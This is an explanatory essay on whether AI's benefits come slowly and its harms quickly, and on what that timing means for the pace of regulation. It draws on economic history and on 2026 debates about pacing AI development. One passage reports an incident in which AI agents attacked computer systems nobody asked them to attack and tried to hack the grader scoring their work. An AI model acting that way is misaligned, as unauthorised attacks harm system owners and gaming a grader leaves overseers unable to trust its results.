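# AI's Slow Benefits and Sudden Harms: What the Difference in Timing Means for the Pace of Regulation

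## What does it mean to say that AI helps slowly and harms quickly?

For most people, artificial intelligence (AI) now means large language models, which companies train on vast amounts of text and which can write, answer questions, produce software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. More capable versions appear every few months, but many economists expect the gains in income and productivity to take years or decades, because firms have to reorganise, retrain staff and buy equipment before they benefit from a new technology. Some of the harms, such as a criminal using AI to break into a bank's computers, require none of those changes. If both claims are right, AI's harms may come well before the gains that would make up for them. How fast governments should let the technology advance is then a separate question from whether AI is good or bad overall.

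The Stanford economist Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that production depends on chains of tasks, and that the tasks machines cannot yet do, the "weak links", hold back the output of all the others. This delays the large gains from AI. Yet the same links "may actually speed up the risks", because damage to a single one can do great harm. For example, a bad actor could turn an AI with superhuman programming skill on the financial system or a virology lab. In slides for a May 2026 Stanford talk of the same name, Jones wrote that large benefits "arrive slowly", "but harms can come quickly!"

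Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from the sceptical side. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that AI will spread at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. In a later essay for the institute, they hold to that view for jobs and growth, since a firm must build products, change its workflows and satisfy regulators. But they grant that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI's benefits will come slowly but sees the speed of its harms as grounds for extraordinary government powers over what AI companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

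Jones argues that harm may come quickly because a complex economy can break at a single point, while Kapoor and Narayanan argue that attackers don't have to wait for compliance approval. Neither reason shows that harm will come quickly. Jones writes only "may", and his cases are hypothetical. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack still takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, so some harms also face bottlenecks.

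People also draw different conclusions from the slow arrival of AI's benefits. Jones built the model behind his claim with Christopher Tonetti. According to notes that Princeton (2026) published on a talk about the model, explosive growth might come only after a 75-year delay, which may give humanity time to solve its problems with inequality, politics and existential risk. This is comforting only if the risks come as late as the growth, and on Jones's own account of harm they could come sooner.

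### The vocabulary of delay

A general-purpose technology is one that people come to use across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. These technologies have a diffusion lag, the time between a technology becoming available and its wide, productive use. American factories did not finish moving to electric power until the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June, although Thomas Edison had been experimenting with electric light in the 1870s. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on his blog Conversable Economist, the economist Timothy Taylor expects AI to have only modest effects on growth for "a decade or two".

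Much of the lag comes from complementary investment, the spending on reorganisation, skills, data, software and equipment that a technology needs before it brings benefits. Jones (2025) gave the standard example in *AI and Economic Growth*, a lecture at the San Francisco Fed. Electricity and computers had little effect until firms had redesigned their factories and reorganised to suit them, which took decades. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, the effects of earlier technologies appeared in economic statistics years or decades later, once business processes had adapted.

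Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay splits the lag into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model. Innovation turns the method into products that people can use. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Invention can therefore be fast while diffusion is slow. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace.

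Onset time is the time between a capability becoming available and its first serious effect, good or bad. Disaster planning uses a similar idea. The UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR, 2017) separates slow-onset disasters, such as drought and sea-level rise, from sudden-onset ones, such as earthquakes. Its sudden-onset examples also include the failure of critical infrastructure, which is close to what Jones fears.

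The claim that AI helps slowly and harms quickly can confuse how long effects take to spread with how soon they first appear. People who call the benefits slow usually mean that they take decades to become widespread, while people who call the harms fast usually mean that the first one may happen soon. By those measures, almost any technology would seem to help slowly and harm quickly, because an effect always appears before it becomes widespread. A fair test compares the first benefit with the first harm, or widespread benefit with widespread harm.

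A latent harm is one that builds up or stays hidden for years before anyone recognises it. Loss of skill may be one. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) includes deskilling among the effects of over-reliance on chatbots, and a person who slowly loses the ability to write or calculate unaided will not be able to say when it happened. Harms like this do not fit the slogan, because they are as gradual as most of the benefits.

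### Four properties that the word "fast" hides

When people talk about fast harms and slow benefits, they mix up how soon an effect starts, how fast it grows, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether anyone notices it in time. Even official definitions blur these distinctions. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines a sudden-onset disaster as one triggered by an event that emerges "quickly or unexpectedly", though an event can be quick without being unexpected. Its examples of slow-onset disasters include epidemic disease, which starts small and can then grow very fast.

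A harm can begin suddenly without growing quickly. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents, programs that act on a computer by themselves, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, calls this the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that no one was harmed and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months a comparable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast assumes that capabilities keep climbing while safeguards lag, whereas the incident itself is evidence only that such behaviour can begin without warning.

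How quickly something happens does not determine whether it can be undone. The United States once restricted encryption software and later lifted the restrictions, so a hasty rule can be reversed, though not without some harm. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and a thief who copies a company's secret model keeps the copy. Slow harms can also be irreversible. In theory a gradual disaster is easier to manage than a sudden one, but in practice people often ignore it while its effects accumulate, "sometimes irreversibly so", in the words of *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters*.

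When people compare the timing of AI's benefits and harms, they most often leave out how long each takes to be noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases. Such a failure starts on the first day that doctors rely on the tool, but it can pass for ordinary bad luck until somebody checks the records. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI in robots. They may replace tasks within jobs instead of whole jobs, which makes the disruption harder to see, and the damage may become entrenched before institutions respond. The paper presents this sequence as possible, not universal.

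Whether any of this counts as too fast depends on how long a response takes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the comparison as τ(AI) < τ(response), where τ(AI) is the typical interval between important changes in capability reaching deployment, and τ(response) is the time people need to assess those changes and respond adequately. This inequality seems easy to satisfy, since the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes. Safeguards can still be adequate when the inequality holds, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a company may hold the model back until controls are ready. The gap between capability and control widens only if capability grows faster than control on some common scale, and there is no agreed scale.

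Sorted only by how soon the effect starts, AI already supplies an example of each combination.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | A reasoning model solves in five minutes a mathematical problem that takes Jones an hour or two | New medicines: AI may speed up discovery, but clinical trials take years, as Kapoor and colleagues note |
| Harm | AI agents attack computer systems that nobody asked them to attack, in the incident that worries Amodei | People who lean on chatbots lose skills, an effect that *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* covers |

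Every cell has an example, so the asymmetry cannot be a law about AI in general. The fast benefit is small but real. Jones says that the model makes mistakes and that he got lucky the first time, but he now uses it constantly. A narrower claim is worth testing, that the largest benefits mostly come slowly and the most dangerous harms mostly come quickly, but four examples are too few to settle it.

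### Training, release, deployment and adoption

Pacing means deliberately setting how fast companies train, release and deploy AI, or how fast people adopt it. The word became common in 2026, and people use it for very different policies. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, so that society would have "the option to buy time". Amodei does not use pacing to mean halting training or technical progress, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting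 to very low risk would take many years of slower progress.

Part of the confusion is that a government could slow any of four separate things. Training creates a model from data and computing power. Release is the decision to let people outside the company use the model, either as a service or by publishing its parameters. Deployment puts the model to work in a particular setting, such as a hospital's records system. Adoption is how far people and organisations take it up and rearrange their work around it.

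A delay in training leaves every existing model in use. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. A law firm or factory still learning to use last year's model would hardly notice. Falling prices alone can keep AI use spreading. Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*, summarises a study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis which found that the cost of AI has fallen roughly a thousandfold. A limit on training does not necessarily stop capabilities from rising either. Some current rules apply above a threshold of training computation, but the *International AI Safety Report* warns that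 developers can now improve a model's results by using more computation when it runs.

A delay in release does not stop a company from using the model itself, including to build the next one. Anthropic has promised to limit this slightly. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is absurdly short and, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The promise also shows how narrow a single control can be, since it does not cover selling the model during those two weeks.

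Other controls limit the deployment and adoption of AI. A regulator can require approval before a hospital relies on an AI system, and a professional body can restrict AI-generated legal advice. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a limit on the scale of use, which gives society time to learn about the harms and reduce them. Rules like these can prevent a bad sepsis tool from reaching thousands of patients. They do little to stop an attacker, who needs access to a capable model but no one's approval to use it. The rules also restrict adoption, which most of the slow benefits depend on, and Kapoor and colleagues object to limits on adoption when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Slowing capabilities and limiting adoption are separate projects with different supporters and drawbacks.

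What the timing of AI's effects means for policy depends on three further questions. Do harms really arrive faster than benefits when both are timed the same way? If they do, what pace is best, given that a delay might also hold up benefits that are already late? And which rules could address sudden harms without slowing everything else?

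## How long did earlier technologies take to help, and to hurt?

It is too early to know how long AI's full benefits and harms will take to appear, but historians can measure this for steam, electricity and computing. Economists know the case of electricity best, largely because of the economic historian Paul David. In 1990 he argued that people puzzled by the slow payoff from computers should look at how long American factories took to benefit from the electric motor.

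### Rebuilding factories around the electric motor

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel powered every machine. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts and belts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown of the engine could stop the factory.

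Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. At first most of them put a motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill, one large motor might turn more than a thousand looms. This could save coal, but energy usually made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so even a large saving did little to reduce the firm's costs.

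In the 1890s some owners replaced the long shafts with short ones, each with its own motor, so that one department could run while another stood idle. A few fitted a motor to every machine, an arrangement engineers called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings, since the roof no longer had to carry heavy shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have chosen electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

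Some firms had large gains by 1901, but gains across the country took about two more decades. By Devine's figures, electric motors made up under 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and 78 percent in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts the share at just over half in 1919. It attributes the delay mainly to the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them did not pay. Power from the grid also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional companies brought the price down. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could design around unit drive.

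For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which is output relative to the capital and labour used, grew by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a cause that most factories shared. Many economists now call a lull followed by a surge a productivity J-curve.

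David and Wright attribute the surge to changes in the labour market as well as to electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than they had been a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully, kept their workers longer and had more reason to use them well. The often cited 40-year delay between the first commercial power stations and the benefits of electricity therefore partly reflects the American labour market after 1914. Under a different immigration policy, the surge might have come later or been smaller.

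### Steam, computers and the arithmetic of small shares

Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that its largest effect on British productivity came about 80 years later. He used growth accounting, a method that divides growth in output per worker among its sources. For steam he added two terms:

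contribution of steam = (steam's share of national income × growth in steam power per worker) + gain from cheaper steam power

Steam's small share of national income explains much of the wait. Between 1760 and 1800 steam power per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.1 percent of national income, so the extra power added about 0.004 percentage points a year to growth. Between 1850 and 1870 steam power per worker grew only a little faster, at 5.2 percent a year, but the share had reached 1.2 percent, so the contribution was about fifteen times as large. When Crafts also counted cheaper power and the railways, steam added 0.01 points a year before 1800, 0.02 between 1800 and 1830, and 0.38 at its peak between 1850 and 1870.

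Steam's share stayed small because early engines burned so much coal that water wheels remained competitive. Steam did not catch up with water power in Britain until 1830. High-pressure engines used far less coal, but textile mills could not run them economically until engineers designed a better boiler in the early 1840s.

The first users of a new technology may gain a great deal, but national growth figures barely change while those users make up a tiny part of the economy. British mine owners were pumping water with steam engines before Watt's patent, and almost none of that benefit appears in the growth statistics.

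The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics" (discussed in Kishtainy, 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*). American output per worker in the non-farm business sector grew by 1.36 percent a year from 1974 to 1990 and 1.54 percent from 1991 to 1995. Annual growth then rose to 2.43 percent between 1996 and 2001, and information technology accounted for 1.79 percentage points of that.

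But computers had been contributing all along. Crafts puts information technology's contribution at 0.68 points a year even in 1974–90, the period of Solow's remark, nearly twice steam's highest contribution. By his rough estimate, only about 0.2 points of the difference come from American statisticians adjusting computer prices for quality. He suggests the real paradox was that people expected so much. Kishtainy draws the hopeful lesson that societies have become better at using new technologies.

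### The shrinking wait for adoption

David and Crafts studied economies near the technological frontier. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag varied widely across technologies and countries. They adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

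Their method works because a technology tends to spread along a similar curve in every country. A later arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and the size of the shift gives the adoption lag. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) applies the idea to 25 technologies in 139 countries and also measures how far each curve lies below the others, which shows how intensively people use the technology after it arrives.

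Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power, and found an average lag of 41 years. The mean was 117 years for mechanical spindles, 49 for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. The lag was about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later a technology was invented, so at that rate a technology invented a century later arrives in about a third of the time.

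These averages measure when a technology reached a typical country, often a poor one, and are weak evidence of when it brought benefits. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones even after adopting them. Part of the decline in lags also comes from limits in the data. Because 4G launched in 2009 and the data end in 2023, they cannot show a 40-year lag for it, and they leave out countries that had not yet adopted it.

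The starting dates are also inconsistent. The study counts 4G from its commercial launch, but electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell, which helps explain why the latter two took 37 and 56 years. Still, the lags have probably shortened. The study dates both personal computers and mobile phones from 1973, early enough for long lags to show up, and each averaged 14 years.

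### Boilers, wires and cars

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful American steamboat in 1807, and passengers benefited at once. The first deadly boiler explosion came less than a decade later, when the *Washington* blew up during a trial run near Marietta, Ohio, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology. By one estimate, steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

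Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. The pumps that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the crew kept the fire going to save time. As the water level fell, the fire weakened the exposed metal. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, write that people at the time knew low water was dangerous but did not know why. Many thought the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, probably the first federal grant for scientific research. The institute's researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the hydrogen theory, but the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the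 report.

Congress passed a steamboat safety law in July 1838, after three disasters in under three months had killed more than 300 people. The law barred inspectors from having an interest in making boilers or steam engines. But the boat owner paid the inspector five dollars for each inspection, and the law set no standard for a safe boiler. Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, counts more than 700 further deaths in steamboat disasters between 1847 and 1852. A second law in 1852 created a federal inspection service. Its inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and made owners fit a safety valve in a locked case so that crews could not tamper with it.

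To find out whether the steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852 worked, Langlois and colleagues estimated how far steamboats carried people each year and related explosions to the trend over time, the age of the fleet and crowding. Travel had been getting safer since well before either law. Deaths per million person-miles fell from 1.15 in 1830, the worst year, to 0.16 in 1850 and 0.04 in 1860. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. After the 1852 law, there were about 65 percent fewer explosions per mile than the other factors would predict.

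The size of that effect is uncertain. The actual rate was 77 percent below the same researchers' projection of the earlier trend in 1853, but only 42 percent below it by 1860, so the law may partly have sped up safety improvements that were coming anyway. Better pumps and gauges were also spreading around 1850. Inspection did not prevent the worst American marine disaster, the 1865 explosion of the *Sultana*, which was carrying more than 2,400 people, over six times its legal capacity. By some estimates, 1,800 of them died.

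Electricity caused harm early, but it also removed an older danger. Sparks from early motors could set fire to the lint in a textile mill. But in factories driven by shafts and belts, fire spread through the holes cut in floors and walls for the belts. Devine found that many manufacturers paid lower fire insurance premiums after they switched to electric drive. Outside the factory, overhead lighting wires killed workers and passers-by in American cities in the 1880s. In 1897, engineers and insurers agreed on a national code for safe wiring, about two decades before the productivity surge.

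Cars have killed people since the 1890s, and as with steamboats, each mile became safer long before national regulation. In the United States, deaths per million vehicle-miles fell from 0.18 in 1923–27 to 0.06 in 1957, according to Langlois and colleagues, but the rate fell only 8 percent over the next ten years. Congress passed a national vehicle safety law in 1966, and the rate fell 39 percent between 1967 and 1977, although lower speed limits after the 1973 oil crisis must have contributed. Even with a low risk per mile, people drive so much that road crashes now kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide.

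### Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had harmed workers and that its particles were sharp and jagged like glass, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. *The Precautionary Principle in the 20th Century*, the book edition of the agency's study, reports that asbestos was by then killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain. Researchers expected past exposure to cause another 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in Western Europe over the following 35 years. Asbestos was killing almost as many people in Britain each year as steamboat explosions had killed in the whole United States in three decades. Britain in the 1990s had over four times as many people as the United States in 1830, but its annual deaths from asbestos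 were far more than four times as high as American deaths from steamboat explosions.

The danger of asbestos was recognised early, but the harm was latent. The disease takes decades to develop, so employers who exposed workers in 1930 saw few of the deaths they were causing. The European Environment Agency adds a political reason for delay, which is that the costs of prevention are tangible and soon fall on identifiable people, whereas the costs of doing nothing are vague, spread out and far away. In many of its cases, the agency also found that no institution was responsible for responding to early warnings.

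Leaded petrol did both sudden and slow harm. American companies began selling it in about 1923, and within two years several workers who made the lead additive had died of poisoning. Some cities and states banned the fuel, the federal government held an inquiry, and sales resumed in 1926 with precautions for workers. Those precautions did not protect the public from lead in exhaust fumes, and the inquiry did not settle whether small amounts of it would cause harm over many years. Researchers later linked such exposure to damage in children's brains, but the United States did not begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s.

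Governments can respond quickly to a harm that has stayed hidden for decades, as they did with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Companies began selling CFCs in about 1930, partly because they were safer to breathe and less flammable than earlier refrigerants. The first credible warning that they might destroy the ozone layer came over forty years later, in 1974, and governments agreed to cut production thirteen years after that, in 1987. It helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes.

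Workers replaced by machines suffered a slow harm that no safety inspector could have measured. The spinning jenny made yarn cheaper in the 1760s, and Kishtainy notes that weavers' wages rose along with demand for their work. Later the power loom destroyed their trade. In the mid-nineteenth century Friedrich Engels found hand-loom weavers in Manchester working 18 hours a day for collapsing pay.

Economists disagree about how typical the weavers were. The historian Robert Allen found that real wages in Britain stagnated for decades while output per worker rose, and began to keep pace only after the mid-1800s. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, denies that the Industrial Revolution is a template for how a technology can do major damage to workers' living standards. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because steam added almost nothing to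 productivity before 1830. It can hardly explain wages across the whole economy in those years, but a new machine could still ruin a single trade.

### Comparing the dates

The table puts these histories side by side. A tilde marks a date that is approximate, disputed or different from country to country.

| Technology | First commercial use | Wide use | Measurable productivity gain | First recognised serious harm | First effective regulation |
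|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, Britain | ~1770s (Watt's engine) | ~1830 | After 1830, peak 1850–70 | ~1820s–40s, ruin of hand-loom weavers | None for the weavers |
| Steamboats, US | 1807 | ~1830s | No separate estimate | 1816 | 1852, after a weak law in 1838 |
| Electricity, US | 1882 | ~1919, half of factory power | 1919–29 | ~1880s, deaths from overhead wires | ~1897 |
| Cars, US | ~1890s | ~1920s | No agreed date | ~1890s | ~1966 |
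| Computers, US | ~1951 | ~1980s–90s | Modest 1974–90, large 1996–2001 | No single event | No single law |
| Asbestos, Britain | ~1880 | ~1950s | None measured | 1898 | 1998, after weaker rules |
| Leaded petrol, US | ~1923 | ~1930s | None measured | ~1924 for workers, ~1970s for children | ~1970s |
| CFCs | ~1930 | ~1950s | None measured | 1974 | ~1987 |

For steamboats, electric wiring and cars, the first recognised serious harm came within about a decade of first commercial use, whereas electricity took 40 years to speed up national productivity and steam took 80. This is not a fair test of whether harm comes sooner than help, because it compares the first accident with a gain across a whole economy.

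A technology's first benefit usually comes before its first harm, since people rarely pay for something that doesn't help anyone. Passengers were travelling on Fulton's boat nine years before the *Washington* exploded, and printers and textile firms were using electric motors in the 1880s. Sometimes the gap was short. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, doctors were using them within weeks, and the European Environment Agency dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896.

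Widespread benefits and widespread harms did not always arrive in the same order. Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs did their intended jobs from the start, and the damage peaked decades later. Steamboats were most dangerous per mile early on and became safer as traffic grew. Cars also became safer per mile, but driving grew so fast that total deaths kept rising for decades.

More visible harms were not always regulated faster. Steamboat explosions were easy to see, yet an effective law took 36 years from the first deadly one. Governments reacted to CFCs in about a third of that time, although nobody could see the damage without instruments. Latent harms were not always the deadliest either, since road deaths, which everyone can see, far outnumber deaths from asbestos. But latent harms often did great damage before anyone acted, because the exposure had already happened by the time people were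 dying in large numbers.

### What eight cases can and cannot predict about AI

The European Environment Agency chose these cases from hazards that turned out to be real. A reader who knew only the fourteen cases in its first volume, which include benzene, acid rain and mad cow disease, would conclude that every early warning deserves action. Estimating how often warnings prove right would require counting false alarms too. The agency's second volume has a separate chapter on false positives, according to an outline by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013).

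Economists also select their cases, but in the opposite direction. They study steam and electricity because both eventually transformed the economy, and they rarely do growth-accounting studies of technologies that were expected to do the same but disappointed. David and Wright also worry that researchers use the label "general-purpose technology" so freely that history may not be long enough to contain all the revolutions it implies. Even the accepted cases are few and overlap in time, and each had its own circumstances, such as the labour shortage that helped electricity in the 1920s.

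The table omits nuclear fission, which did enormous harm before it brought almost any civilian benefit. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and in 1945 the United States used it to destroy two cities, nearly a decade before a reactor first supplied electricity to a grid. The harm came first because a government wanted it and spent heavily to bring it about. The harms in the table are all accidents, side effects or lost livelihoods, whereas Jones and Amodei most fear that people will use AI as a weapon. We can therefore learn something from steamboat boilers about how AI systems might fail by accident, but very little about how quickly attackers might use AI.

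Predictions about how soon AI will bring benefits depend on the starting date. If we count from 1956, when AI got its name, it has already taken longer than electricity did, but ChatGPT appeared only in 2022. Kishtainy expects AI to raise productivity faster than earlier general-purpose technologies did, if computing is any guide, though without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts project. Shortening adoption lags also suggest faster gains. Such gains would weaken the case that AI's benefits come late, although new technologies might also spread their harms faster than old ones did.

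AI may also differ from earlier technologies. Crafts notes that the Industrial Revolution mattered most for a new method of invention, and if AI speeds up research, its effects could build on one another in a way that steam's did not. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies gradually. But if AI eventually replaces human labour in most domains, he thinks the closest comparisons would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions as a whole, rather than any single machine. Factories needed 40 years to profit from electricity, and people spent most of that time replacing buildings, rearranging machines and learning new jobs. If AI could do much of that work itself, the delay might be shorter.

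## Why might one technology help slowly and hurt quickly?

American manufacturers waited decades for the full benefit of electricity because they first had to rebuild their factories. AI's benefits may be delayed too, because firms spend heavily on changes that the statistics miss, working products take longer to develop than the models behind them, and the tasks that machines cannot do limit the gains from those they can. Harms may avoid these delays, depending on who causes them and how.

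### Investment that the statistics miss

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who named the productivity J-curve, explain the early lull partly as an accounting problem. Much of a firm's complementary investment is intangible, such as retraining staff. Statisticians count the people who do this work but mostly leave out what they produce, so productivity looks too low while the work is going on. It looks too high later, when the intangible assets help to produce goods that the statistics do include and the extra output looks like pure efficiency.

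Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units of goods a year. For two years, 10 of them reorganise the work instead of making goods. In the third year, those 10 return to production, and the 100 workers make 110 units.

| Year | Goods made | Reorganisation work, valued at cost | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
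| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 110 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and later jumps by 22 percent. If the reorganisation is counted as output, productivity never falls and later rises by only 10 percent. Even this overstates the gain in efficiency, because the firm invested the equivalent of 20 units. If interest and wear cost a fifth of that investment each year, 4 of the 10 extra units only cover those costs, and the true gain is 6 percent.

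These errors can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that correcting for the intangible investment that went with computers and software would put American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 percent above the official level. But the delay in the example is partly real, since customers get fewer goods for two years. And no one can tell from a weak productivity figure whether firms are investing for a later gain or have bought something that doesn't work. Some economists think the upturn from AI has begun. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, Imas sees signs of it in recently revised aggregate data.

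### Methods, applications and adoption

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage between invention and diffusion has its own speed limit. To show why applications lag behind methods, they compare two systems that learn from their own experience. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and the better data they collect there improves the software. That loop took more than two decades, because a crash does far more harm than a lost game and developers could extend the driving only a little at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably a "capability-reliability gap". The gap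 also delays less dangerous products, such as agents that book travel.

Testing does not always reveal the gap. The sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases had looked accurate in its developer's own tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting a diagnosis that a doctor had already made. Failures like this make organisations cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor, with colleagues, listed about 50 ways institutions use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example to predict crime or set insurance premiums. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

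Developers also lack much of the knowledge they need, because a firm's staff know many things that nobody has written down, and hospitals may be unwilling or legally unable to share their records. Each sector, and sometimes each organisation, may therefore have to learn for itself how to use AI.

Adoption is slower than the number of users suggests. One study found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached only 20 percent in three years. But computers were expensive, while anyone could try a chatbot for little or nothing. Most people also used AI so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. AI use has grown a lot since then, but trying a tool is still different from rearranging work around it.

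Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold no matter how fast AI methods improved. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, because the group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. The group may be right about some limits. A much better AI could write the missing software and perhaps work out how an office runs by watching it. But it could not easily shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies would, or should, let AI developers quickly scale up experiments on people.

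### Weak links and the task model

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded because its rubber O-ring seals had become brittle in the cold. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, in which one poor component can ruin a product even if the others are good. Jones applies the idea to radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, since reading scans is only part of the job.

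Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this for the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Output depends on many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Firms automate a task once a machine produces more per dollar than a worker. The tasks are complements, so more of one does not easily make up for less of another. Economists measure how easily one task can substitute for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Infinite productivity in a single task would make total output infinite if σ were 1 or more, but below 1 the remaining tasks keep output finite. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, the average in a review of many studies of how easily firms swap workers for machines.

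There is also some more direct evidence that tasks are complements. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of income that American businesses pay for it has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. Computers became so cheap and plentiful that other inputs became the scarce part of production.

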